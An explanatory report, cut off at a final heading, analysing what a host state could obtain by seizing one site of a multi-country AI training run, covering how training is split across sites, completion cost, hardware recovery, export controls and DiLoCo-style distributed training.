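# What a host state obtains by seizing one site of a multi-country AI training run

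## How one training run is divided among sites in several countries

A multi-country training run trains a single AI model at computing sites in two or more countries. Few places have enough electricity and chips for the largest models, so developers have a practical reason to spread the work. Governments that help pay for a model may also want some of the training done on their own soil. Each host state (the country where a site is located) has the physical means to seize that site. What it would obtain depends largely on how the engineers divided the work. No public record shows a state seizing a site during a run, so the evidence comes from calculations, published accounts of training practice, and experiments on much smaller models.

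### What happens in a training step

A large language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer turns these lists into new lists of the same length, called activations. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every token that could come next.

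Training adjusts the weights to improve those probabilities. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, an online guide to training on many chips, divides the work into three steps, starting with the forward pass. In this step, a batch of text runs through all the layers, and the software compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually came next to compute a single number, the loss. Each token contributes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is near zero if the model was almost certain of that token and grows as the probability falls.

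The backward pass then runs from the last layer to the first, using the chain rule to calculate how the loss would change if each weight or activation changed slightly. These rates of change are called gradients. In the weight update, an algorithm called the optimizer uses the gradients to move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the next batch begins.

Most optimizers transform the gradient before using it to change the weights. Adam, a very common one, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its past gradients (*m*) and one of their squares (*v*). It then changes the weight in proportion to *m*/√*v*, so a weight with erratic gradients changes in smaller steps. These averages, called the optimizer state, are useful only for further training, and someone who only wants to use the model can discard them. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights,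 normally with the optimizer state. The software writes one to disk at intervals so that a crash does not wipe out the whole run.

### An illustrative run

As an example, a dense model, in which every token uses every weight, could have 1 trillion weights in 100 layers. Its width, which is the length of the list of activations for each token, would be 28,672. A standard layer of that width has about 9.9 billion weights (12 times the square of the width), so 100 layers have roughly 1 trillion.

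Training covers 20 trillion tokens. Each token requires about six arithmetic operations per weight, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass, so the run needs 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. It takes 90 days on five equal sites in five countries, which together process about 2.6 million tokens a second.

At 16 bits each, the weights occupy 2 terabytes (TB), which fits on a single solid-state drive and is all one needs to store to run the model. Training takes more storage. The software keeps each weight at 32 bits, because many updates are too small to register in a 16-bit number, and stores two 32-bit statistics with it. That makes 12 bytes per weight, or about 12 TB for the full training state.

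### Four ways to divide the work

*How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook *How to Scale Your Model*, compares the main methods of dividing training among chips by the point at which communication between the chips becomes the bottleneck. Communication limits also largely determine which methods can be used across a border, where links are longer and carry less data per second than those inside a building.

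The simplest method, data parallelism, gives every site a full copy of the model and a different share of the text. Each site does its own forward and backward pass, the sites average their gradients, and all of them make the same update, so the copies stay identical. The sites send gradients across borders or, with low-communication training algorithms, exchange accumulated weight changes less often. Each site's text can stay in its own country, but the host state has every weight on its soil throughout the run. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) name this exposure as a drawback in *Unextractable Protocol Models*. They work at Pluralis Research, which develops training by many independent participants who do not trust one another.

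Fully sharded data parallelism, a memory-saving variant, can still expose the whole model to one host state. Each device stores only a share of the weights, gradients and optimizer state and, according to the lecture notes *CS336 Lecture 7*, obtains other parameters on demand. If a project used this scheme across five countries, each site would store a fifth of the model, but the other four fifths would pass through it in every step. A host that recorded the incoming weights during one step would have all the model's weights.

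Pipeline parallelism divides the model by depth into stages, which are consecutive blocks of layers. In the illustrative run, one country would hold layers 1 to 20, the next layers 21 to 40, and so on. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes how two parties, Alice and Bob, can train a model split this way. Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest. Alice runs the input through her layer and sends the activations to Bob. Bob completes the forward pass, computes the loss, runs the backward pass through his layers and sends Alice the gradients at the boundary, which she uses to finish the backward pass through her layer. Neither party sends the other any weights. With more than two parties, the first site needs the input tokens and the last needs the tokens the model should have predicted, but the sites in between need no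 text because they receive only activations and gradients.

Martic and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, wanted an arrangement in which nobody could run or train the model without the consent of all the parties. Cryptography can in principle provide that, but they put the overhead at more than a thousandfold for each multiplication on encrypted numbers, and at more than 24-fold for secure multiparty computation, in which the parties calculate jointly on secret shares. Eight years later, Long and colleagues still call the overhead of cryptographic solutions prohibitive at scale. Splitting the model adds far less overhead but gives a much weaker guarantee, because a party that holds some of the layers can try to train replacements for the rest.

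Tensor parallelism splits each layer across the sites. Each site holds a slice of every weight matrix and multiplies the activations by its slice, and the sites must add up their partial results before the next operation can start. In the usual layout this happens twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass. For the illustrative model that makes 400 sums per step, done one after another and each limited by the slowest link. Engineers therefore use this method between chips that are close together. Over long distances it would be very slow, and a project would choose it only if keeping whole layers out of any one country mattered much more than how long the run took. Each site stores part of every layer and no complete layer, but it receives the completed sums, so its host could observe activations from the full depth of the model.

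A mixture-of-experts model can be divided by placing its experts in different countries. Many of the model's layers contain a set of alternative sub-networks (the experts) and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. The token's activations travel to the sites that hold the chosen experts, and the outputs travel back. Gradients later take the reverse route, while each expert's weights stay at its site. The parts that every token uses, such as the router, normally exist in full at every site, because each site needs them to process its share of the text. A host state that seized one site would get all of these shared parts and some of the experts. The illustrative model is dense, so it has no experts to distribute, but many large models do.

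The figures below show what one site of five would hold and send in the illustrative run.

| Division | Weights at the site (16-bit) | Training state at the site | Sent out of the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 1 trillion (2 TB) | 12 TB | about 2 TB of gradients per exchange |
| Stages | 20 whole layers, 200 billion (0.4 TB) | 2.4 TB | 57 kilobytes per token forward and as much back, for a middle stage |
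| Slices | a fifth of every matrix, 200 billion (0.4 TB) | 2.4 TB | at least 57 kilobytes per token at each of 400 sums |

At 2.6 million tokens a second, a boundary between stages carries about 147 gigabytes a second in each direction, a heavy load that modern long-distance fibre can handle. If sites held slices instead of stages, each site would send about 59 terabytes a second, roughly 200 times what a middle stage sends. Compression can reduce the traffic between stages. Long and colleagues cite a lossless method for compressing activations and their gradients, which was used in Node0, a public training run over the internet.

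Large runs usually combine several methods, so you can tell little from a method's name about what one country holds. Long and colleagues picture the run as a grid in which each row is a complete pipeline and each column contains the replicas of a single stage. What a host state holds depends on which part of the grid lies within its borders. A state whose site houses a whole row has every layer, although no single chip holds them all, while a state whose site houses a column has only many copies of the same stage.

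### Who proposes such runs and who builds the sites

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a detailed plan for a multi-country project. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Forethought, a research organisation, models the project on Intelsat, the international satellite consortium. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with countries essential to the chip supply chain, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Half of the project's data centers would be in the US and the rest in other founding countries. The leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches for the data centers. Each founder would also receive part of the encrypted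 weights, and two thirds of the founders would have to agree before the weights could be decrypted.

These safeguards are explicitly meant to guard against the US taking full control of the data centers once the project had built AGI. The author doubts that the US would accept the kill switches. A footnote in the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, describes a milder version in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy its own. The plan is a sketch, and its author expects many of the specifics to be wrong. It also doesn't specify how a run would be divided among the data centers, which matters because chips in ordinary use need the weights in readable form during training, however the stored copies are handled.

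*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published through Oxford's AI governance initiative, proposes a project for a different group of members. These are "bridge powers", countries with talent and computing capacity but too little of either to keep pace with the US and China alone. The paper puts the US share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%. The project would be semi-distributed, with a few core facilities, fewer than the number of member states. Networks linking data centers across borders could let some of the members' capacity contribute to pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. Fine-tuning and everyday use could stay at individual sites.

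The building blocks listed in the paper include Jupiter, a German supercomputer with 24,000 graphics processors, and five planned European "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Another is a collaboration between GENCI, the French supercomputing agency, and the University of Bristol on federated learning, in which each center contributes to shared training but keeps its data on site. Concentrated computing will still have a marginal performance advantage, according to the paper. It recommends that the partnership minimize its use of computing capacity in non-member states, partly because a host could cut off access in a crisis. A member state could also cut off access if it fell out with its partners.

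Both of these are proposals. The large sites now being built abroad belong mostly to commercial ventures, the best known being Stargate UAE near Abu Dhabi. When work began in May 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described the 1-gigawatt data center as part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus, the largest such deployment outside the US, with the Emirati company G42 leading the consortium. The partners include the American companies OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco, and the Japanese investor SoftBank. As of late October 2026, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), the first 200 megawatts were due before the end of the year and everything beyond the first gigawatt was still only planned.

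War has already changed the UAE's plans for its AI campus. Iranian strikes damaged Amazon data centers in the country in March 2026, and an Iranian military video named Stargate as a target the following month. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the Emirates will replace the single campus with a dispersed network of smaller, hardened sites. The National notes that this reduces performance, since large training runs work best when the chips are close together. Dispersal protects against missiles but not against seizure by the host state, because all the sites are still in the UAE.

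The company that operates a site may be based in a different country from the site itself. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 data center projects outside the US and gives an initial estimate, based on public data, that American companies operate 48% of them, weighted by investment value. The paper concludes that an operator's home government has legal leverage over machines abroad, and that building data centers locally does not by itself give a country control over them. A host state can take that control by force if it seizes the site.

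*The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, a Brookings scoping paper from August 2026, sorts the risks for the US into four groups. Spies or insiders might steal weights and other secrets, or sabotage the site. Local law, even in close allies, may let the host government compel a company to disclose data or alter its operations. A country that hosts a large share of American capacity gains leverage that would be hard to undo. The buildings are also open to physical attack. Brookings sees the policy question as which assets and workloads can go to which jurisdictions and on what conditions, and does not argue against foreign sites as such. Answering that question requires some idea of what a host could get from each kind of workload.

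On 20 November 2026 President Trump threatened American companies that build data centers abroad with "a tremendous tax". Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*, reports that Trump gave no rate, date or list of companies and had not yet told his own officials. Trump singled out a project in Finland. TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*, citing the BBC, identifies it as a $15 billion investment by Google. Four days before the threat, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says he plans to penalise US tech companies*, his administration had issued rules against remote access to advanced American chips. The rules are meant to stop China from training its best models on such chips.

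A tax, if it ever came, would discourage American companies from adding foreign sites to their training runs. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* suggests that it could also lead Gulf states to speed up their own AI development. Sites with local owners and staff would be easier for a host state to take over if they ever joined a foreign-led run.

### What counts as a seizure

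A seizure occurs when the host state takes control of a site against the will of the project that runs it. Theft by hackers is a different event because the project keeps the site. A court order of the kind Brookings describes is also different, because the operator hands over data and keeps operating. A state may well prefer these quieter methods and may use them for months before an open takeover.

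The outcome of a seizure depends heavily on how much warning the project has. In a sudden takeover, soldiers or police reach the machine halls while the chips are still running. The current weights of that site's part of the model are in memory, recent checkpoints may be on disk, and the project can react only from a distance, by cutting the network link, revoking passwords or using a kill switch if it has one. With a few days' notice, the project can erase disks, pull out its specialists and perhaps disable the hardware. But a slow crisis also gives the host time to put its own people into the building or start recording what passes through the cables.

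The attitude of the staff matters about as much. Memory chips lose their contents soon after the power goes off, so one hostile technician can quickly destroy the live weights by cutting the power. If staff refuse to help, the host state gets the equipment but no explanation of which file holds which part of which layer. Cooperative staff can shut the run down in good order, save a last checkpoint and show the state how to load it. Many employees will be citizens of the host state with families there, so the project cannot assume that they will side with it.

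The host state therefore gains the most from a sudden takeover with cooperative staff, and the least from a long public dispute in which staff wipe the disks before the site is seized. Even when the run is divided in the same way, the state can obtain the full value of the weights in the first case and none of it in the second.

### Completion cost

A fifth of a model's weights produces nothing useful on its own, but it may save much more or much less than a fifth of the work of building a complete model. The completion cost is therefore a better measure of what the state gains than the share of weights it seized. It is the computation needed to reach an equivalent model from the seized material, as a share of the computation needed to train that model from scratch. The completion cost is 0 for a full set of finished weights and 1 for material that saves no computation. In the illustrative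 run, a completion cost of 0.1 would represent 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

Martic and colleagues defined an early version of this quantity, the hardness of model completion. They assume an adversary who has all the training data and some of the trained weights. Hardness is the expected computation needed by the fastest available retraining method, as a fraction of the computation used in the original training. Both amounts are measured up to the same level of loss. The last small improvements in loss usually take a large part of the computation, so a state that settled for a slightly worse model might need far less. Dividing that smaller amount by the computation used to train the better original would make the seized weights look more useful than they were.

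The excludability ratio defined by Long and colleagues is nearly the same as the completion cost. They count two models as equivalent if their performance differs by no more than a set tolerance, for example 0.5 points of perplexity (the exponential of the average loss). Their numerator also includes the computation that an attacker uses to take part in the run. Suppose a state supplied one of five equal sites throughout the run, then seized it and needed 30% of the original computation to finish the model. The completion cost would be 0.3, while the excludability ratio would be 0.5 if the site's fifth of the work counted as participation.

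The typical attacker that Long and colleagues consider also differs from a host state. It controls at most about 1% of the machines and collects the model piece by piece, leaving the run and rejoining under new names until it has held every stage. To prevent this, they propose boundary transforms, which are random matrices folded into the weights on both sides of a split so that parts saved at different times no longer fit together. A host state has a fifth of the machines in the illustrative run and holds the same part of the model throughout.

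Any measurement of how much retraining it takes to complete a partial model is an upper bound. Martic and colleagues tried a handful of retraining methods and thought it likely that much faster ones exist. A government that had seized a site worth billions of dollars would have a strong reason to look for them.

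## The seized hardware and how long it would take to repeat the run

However much computation remains, the host state needs machines to do it, and the seized site supplies some. The most expensive are the accelerators, chips built to do huge numbers of multiplications at once, which the industry still calls GPUs (graphics processing units). A dense network of switches and optical cables connects them, and without it thousands of chips could not work on one model. Storage servers hold the training text and the checkpoints. Electrical transformers, batteries and generators power the building, and pumps and chillers remove the heat.

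The host may already control part of the site's operation. Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, writes that at Stargate UAE, G42 pays for the campus and runs the buildings, while American firms such as OpenAI and Oracle would operate the AI systems inside. A state that took over a similar site would keep the staff who run the power and cooling but would probably lose those who run the cluster.

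Chavez estimates that the first gigawatt of that campus will hold around 100,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips and cost about $14.4 billion. Both figures date from 2025 and look low for a full gigawatt. Each chip, with its share of the servers, network and cooling, draws about 2 kilowatts, so 100,000 would use about 200 megawatts, the capacity due at the end of 2026. A gigawatt could power roughly 500,000 chips, and $14.4 billion would then come to less than $30,000 per chip, including the building. The headline of Stan's 2026 report gives $30 billion, possibly for a different part of the campus.

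The illustrative run is small by comparison. Its 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations over 90 days average about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ a second. If a current chip sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second in training (a fair assumption, though the rate varies with the software), the five sites together need about 15,400 chips, or about 3,100 each. A site of that size would draw about 6 megawatts. Its chips together have far more memory than the 12 TB of training state requires, so one site could train the whole model alone, but more slowly.

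### From completion cost to time

Suppose all the sites together perform P operations a day. The original run then takes P × D operations, where D is its planned length in days. Finishing the model from the seized material takes c × P × D, where c is the completion cost. The seized site works at a rate of s × P, where s is its share of the total compute. Dividing the work by the rate cancels P:

T = c × D / s

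In the illustrative run, the original training takes 90 days (D) and the seized site holds a fifth of the machines (s = 0.2). A state that seized nothing useful except the machines would have to repeat all the work (c = 1), which would take 450 days. It would need 270 days at c = 0.6 and 45 days at c = 0.1. The state beats the original 90 days only if c is below s, which means the other seized material must save more than four fifths of the work.

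The project still has the other four sites. Even if it lost every copy of the model and started over, it would finish in 90 / 0.8 = 112.5 days, almost a year before a host that started from scratch on the same day.

A state that owns other suitable clusters can repeat the run faster. If their combined capacity is a share e of the original run's total, the divisor becomes s + e.

| Other compute, as a share of the run's total | Days at c = 1 | Days at c = 0.6 |
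|---|---|---|
| None | 450 | 270 |
| 0.05 | 360 | 216 |
| 0.2 | 225 | 135 |
| 0.8 | 90 | 54 |

These are best cases, because older chips in other cities will not add their full capacity to a single run.

The seized site may also be much larger than the run required. If the 3,100 chips were in a hall of 100,000 and the rest were serving customers, the state could use them all. Its s would be about 6.5, and if it had the data and the code, it could repeat the whole run in two weeks. How the project had divided the weights would then hardly matter. The long waits in the table apply to runs that use every chip at their sites. A run that kept five sites of 100,000 chips busy for 90 days would use about 3.9 × 10²⁷ operations, and a host with one of those sites would again need 450 days to repeat it.

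Training methods also improve while the state is computing. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, cites research showing that the compute needed for a model of given ability halves about every eight months. On that trend, by day 450 a newcomer could train an equivalent model with about 28% of the original compute, and freely available models might have caught up as well. Waiting to start would gain the host little, at least if it can't change methods partway through. Its best choice would be to wait 87 days and then train for 351, finishing on day 438, only 12 days sooner than if it had started immediately.

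### Failures, spare parts and the maker's support

The formula assumes that the site runs at full capacity throughout, but large clusters break down often. Meta reported that its 2024 training run for Llama 3 405B, on about 16,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. It attributed nearly three fifths of the stops to the GPUs. At the same rate per chip, a site with 3,100 chips would stop about three times every two days. Each time, a person or a program has to find the fault, take out the bad machine and restart from a checkpoint.

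If each of those GPU faults had permanently destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 10% of its chips a year. That is a pessimistic reading, since a restart clears many faults. With a constant failure rate λ and no replacements, the site's capacity shrinks exponentially and the time becomes

T = −ln(1 − λcD/s) / λ

At a failure rate of 10% a year, the 450 days grow to about 480 and the 270 days to about 280, so ordinary wear would slow the state down but not stop it. The run would never finish if the average chip lasted no longer than cD/s, which is 450 days for a run from scratch, but there is no sign of a failure rate that high in Meta's record. Newer chips in denser, liquid-cooled racks may fail more often, and a crew new to the cluster would take longer over each repair.

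The state could strip broken servers for parts. Buying new ones would be harder, since most advanced accelerators are American designs and US law lets the Commerce Department block their export without congressional approval. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that on 17 November 2026 the department said it would restrict shipments to Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. A country that had just seized an American-equipped site could expect restrictions at least as strict.

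Drivers and firmware already on the machines would keep working, but fixes for newly found faults would stop coming through official channels. The site might also lose its usual monitoring, such as NVIDIA's managed service, Fleet Intelligence. A small program on each server sends health data to NVIDIA's cloud and receives alerts. The service also checks cryptographically that the hardware and its configuration are genuine. Replacing it with the site's own tools would be tedious but feasible, partly because the service builds on open-source software.

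Penalties for breach of contract are a weaker threat. Chavez expects the export licences for the Gulf to require logging, audits and American inspection rights, and the agreement between Microsoft and G42 provides for financial penalties and arbitration in London. Such terms can cost the host's companies money abroad, but they do not stop the seized chips from running.

### Location checks and remote disabling

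NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that the company's GPUs have no kill switches that would let someone turn them off remotely. It argues that they should not have any, because hackers would eventually find and use them. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. A host state could not easily verify that the GPUs have no kill switches and might worry about it, but it would probably run the chips anyway.

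In 2025 NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool for customers that can show where chips are. NVIDIA says the data is read-only and the software cannot change how a GPU is configured or run. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require the tool at "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the US. The tool covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs so far, and NVIDIA also inspects customer sites after delivery. The company has not disclosed how it would enforce the requirement or what the penalties would be (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

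The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify where advanced chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options: inspections, company attestations and signals from the chips. The US semiconductor association called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", while Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could verify chip locations. The Senate has put the bill into its version of the annual defense act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). As of early December 2026, Congress had not settled the final text.

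Location checks would do little against a seizure, because they are meant to catch smugglers and seized chips can stay where the project put them. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, notes that the act would reveal where processors are but provide no means of disabling them. If the state did want to move the chips, it could probably hide the move. *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) argues that simple location signals are easy to disable or route through a proxy.

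Operating licences that expire, however, could limit how long a state can use seized chips. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* describes rules Foster proposed in 2025 to keep chips from starting up without a valid export licence. Infobae reports that he now plans a bill for 2027 that would require each advanced processor to have an operating licence and verify it before connecting. Suppose such licences lasted 30 days and the issuer refused to renew them after a seizure. The illustrative site could then do at most 0.2 × 30 / 90, or about 7%, of a full run before the licences expired. A state with material at c = 0.6 would get a ninth of the way. The state could still finish a nearly complete model, and its engineers could try to break the lock on the chips in its own laboratories.

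No such licence exists yet. The kill switches in Forethought's plan would therefore need either new chips or controls elsewhere in the building, such as on the power supply, which the host could repair or bypass.

### What the takeover itself may destroy

The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers give some idea of the damage a fight over a site would do. Brookings mentions structural damage and loss of power at three facilities, as well as water damage from the fire suppression systems. Disabling the cooling, transformers or generators is enough to take a large cluster offline, even if every chip survives. Large transformers can take many months to replace.

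An operator that wants to deny the site to the host has quieter options. Cutting the power rarely damages the chips, but staff, or the project acting remotely, could erase the encryption keys, corrupt the firmware or wipe the network switches' settings. A capable team would need days or weeks to restore those settings. How hard it is to destroy the chips by hand depends on the size of the site. GB300s usually come in racks of 72, so the illustrative site has about 43 racks, which a few determined people could wreck in an afternoon, while a site with 100,000 chips has about 1,400 racks.

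With enough warning, the operator could remove some of the hardware. Brookings notes that standalone chips such as NVIDIA's H100 are portable enough to smuggle, while Cerebras's much larger processors are harder to steal. But removing several thousand chips while a hostile government watched would be difficult, and the operator might hinder the state more by taking the scarce spare parts.

With both kinds of loss included, the formula becomes T = w + cD/(us), where w is the number of days the site is out of action and u is the share of its capacity that the host recovers. If repairs take 60 days and the host recovers 80% of the chips, it needs about 620 days to repeat the run from scratch, or about 400 days if c = 0.6.

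### Nexperia: control of one part of a production chain

The nearest recorded case comes from ordinary chipmaking. In autumn 2025 the Netherlands took control of Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech since 2018. Nexperia makes simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. It makes its silicon wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, and plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut, package and test them. The head of its Chinese unit, quoted in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, said about 70% of all shipments had come from a single plant in Dongguan.

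The Dutch intervention was legal rather than physical. Calatayud and Kirby (2025), in *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner*, report that the economic affairs ministry assumed the power to block or reverse the company's decisions. An Amsterdam court separately suspended the Chinese chief executive and placed all but one of the shares under a trustee, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). These measures secured the headquarters, the European factories and the power to make decisions for the company, but not control of the Dongguan plant.

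China blocked exports from the plant in October. The Independent's *Court orders investigation into China-owned chipmaker Nexperia* reports that Honda had to stop producing some cars and other manufacturers searched for substitutes. Beijing lifted the ban after a meeting between Trump and Xi, and the Dutch ministry suspended its order in November. But the court's measures stayed in force, and the two halves of the company remained split. The Chinese unit accused headquarters of interrupting wafer shipments, while headquarters said the unit was ignoring instructions. In All About Industries' *State intervention paused*, Nexperia denied that deliveries had ever stopped completely. By September 2026, according to Yicai Global, the Chinese unit could not get wafers from the factories abroad, and the Dutch side had no access to the Chinese plants.

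Each half then began replacing what the other had. The Chinese unit started looking for other wafers in the last quarter of 2025, brought in a new production process with Chinese manufacturers by the end of March, and reached early production in July and August. Its head expects the three main product lines to have an all-Chinese supply by the end of 2026. He has every reason to sound confident, but even by his account the replacement will take more than a year. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the Dutch side is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and with outside manufacturers.

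The dispute continues. On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech not to obstruct Nexperia's business or its search for investors, backed by fines that Wingtech says could total up to €300 million. The court-appointed officials overseeing Nexperia say its Chinese subsidiaries are in effect separate and under Wingtech's control. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China, where a court in Dongguan has frozen about 2.1 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets.

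A host state with one stage of a split model would at first be in a similar position to the Dutch, with real assets that depend on parts in other countries. It would have a harder time replacing those parts than Nexperia's Chinese unit, which could turn to other wafer makers. Nobody sells the missing layers of a particular unfinished model, so the state would have to train its own. But if it ever obtained a complete set of weights, it could copy them and would never need the other sites again, unlike a chip factory, which needs new wafers every week.

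## Runs in which every site holds a full copy of the model

When every site holds a full copy of the model, any host state could take all the weights by seizing the site on its territory. Engineers still have a strong reason to use full copies when the sites are far apart, because each site can then train on its own for minutes or hours between exchanges. This requires far less traffic between sites than splitting the model across them.

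Ordinary data parallelism doesn't have this advantage. Suppose the illustrative run takes a step every 20 seconds, on about 51 million tokens. If each site sent its 2 TB of gradients at every step, it would send 800 gigabits a second (Gb/s) on average. A boundary between stages carries about 1,180 Gb/s each way, which is not much more. But the exchange between full copies can wait, whereas the next stage can do nothing with a token until its activations arrive. The ratio between the two kinds of traffic is

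stage traffic / full-copy traffic = d × B / N

where d is the width of the model, N the number of weights and B the number of tokens the whole run processes between exchanges. In the illustrative run the two are equal when B is about 35 million tokens. If the sites exchange only every 100 steps, stages need nearly 150 times as much traffic as full copies.

### DiLoCo step by step

The best-known method for training with rare exchanges is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced it at Google DeepMind. Training proceeds in rounds:

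1. All M sites start with the same shared weights, θ.
2. Each site m trains alone for H steps on its own share of the text, using a variant of Adam, and arrives at its own weights, θₘ.
3. It calculates how far its weights have moved, Δₘ = θ − θₘ, and sends this difference to the others or to a central server.
4. The software averages the differences: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M) / M.
5. A second optimizer, the outer optimizer, updates the shared weights, and the next round begins from there:

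v ← μv + Δ

θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv)

The outer momentum, v, has one number per weight and carries some of the movement of earlier rounds into the current one. With η = 1 and μ = 0, the new shared weights would be the average of the sites' weights. Douillard and colleagues got better results with η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9, and settled on H = 500.

Each site also has its own Adam statistics, which it never sends. The team tried synchronizing them too, but this tripled the traffic and brought no significant improvement.

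In the main test, eight workers continued training a model of 150 million weights and reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower is better). A run that used the same compute and data but exchanged gradients at every step reached 15.30. Perplexity was 2.9% higher when workers exchanged updates every 1,000 steps than when they did so every 50. The largest model tested had only 400 million weights, and adding workers beyond eight helped little.

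### Streaming and asynchronous versions

The original method sends everything at the end of each round while the chips wait. On a 5 Gb/s link, sending the illustrative model's 2 TB would take 53 minutes, and with rounds of 500 steps the chips would be idle about a quarter of the time.

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) reduced the bandwidth needed between sites with three changes, described in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*. They divided the weights into fragments that the sites synchronize at different times, let training continue while a fragment is in transit, and cut each number sent to 4 bits. In their simulations, links of 1 to 5 Gb/s were enough to keep the chips computing 95% of the time for models of 1, 10 and 100 billion weights, while data parallelism needed 100 to 300 Gb/s. The required bandwidth hardly grows with model size because each training step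 takes longer in a larger model, which leaves more time to send the data. The largest model they actually trained had 4 billion weights.

A month later, *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) described a variant that lets a transfer take an entire round. In one comparison, this raised the loss from 2.67 to 2.71, which may be acceptable if the link is very slow.

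These versions still keep the sites in lockstep, so one slow or broken site holds up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a system that removes this dependence. Each group of machines with its own copy of the model (a "learner") trains at its own speed and exchanges fragments of the model with a central synchronizer. The synchronizer can proceed even if only one learner reports, and it gives absent learners a weight of zero. The experiments used 24 fragments and H = 24, so that one fragment is sent at every step. Models of up to 9 billion weights scored about as well as models trained with data parallelism.

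The team also trained a model of 12 billion weights on machines in four regions of the United States. Douillard (2026), in Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that the links between regions ran at 2 to 5 Gb/s and that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. The team calls that comparison somewhat contrived, because a serious conventional run would have reserved more bandwidth.

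For the illustrative run, with a step every 20 seconds, the average traffic would be as follows.

| Division of the run | Sent each way, Gb/s |
|---|---|
| Full copies, exchange at every step | 800 |
| Full copies, H = 24 | 33 |
| Full copies, H = 24, 4-bit numbers | 8 |
| Full copies, H = 500 | 1.6 |
| Full copies, H = 500, 4-bit numbers | 0.4 |
| Stages, at each boundary | 1,180 |

The figures for full copies assume a central synchronizer. They would be 1.6 times as high if the five sites passed the data around in a ring instead.

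### How large these runs have become

One of the largest published models of this kind is Covenant-72B, which independent participants trained over the internet using a method related to DiLoCo. It has 72 billion weights, about a fourteenth as many as the illustrative model. Rahman (2026) reports in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that the participants compressed their updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality, and that the machines spent 94.5% of the time computing. For the much larger runs he models, Rahman expects long gaps between exchanges to waste around 2 to 10% of the compute. Nobody has published a test of this at a trillion weights.

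Companies have also trained frontier models across several data centers, though not necessarily with DiLoCo. According to its 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models, Google split the model within each large group of chips and used data parallelism to link the groups across data centers. Each group therefore held all the weights. OpenAI said when it launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025 that it had pre-trained the model in several data centers at once. In November 2025, Microsoft described its new sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta as a single linked system for AI training. Neither OpenAI's nor Microsoft's statement establishes whether every site held a full copy.

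Keeping a full copy of the model at every site would be the natural choice. The Decoupled DiLoCo paper describes data parallelism as the outermost level of standard pre-training, so the easiest way to divide a large run between buildings is to split it between complete copies. This does not show that DiLoCo itself is already in use for frontier models. Douillard writes that Google is still exploring different approaches, and *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* (Miller, 2026) still described the work as research in July.

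Plans for future runs involve many more sites. Rahman cites a 2025 design by Sevilla and Troynikov that links 23 large data centers with 4,800 km of fibre and draws 10 gigawatts in total.

### What the host state would hold

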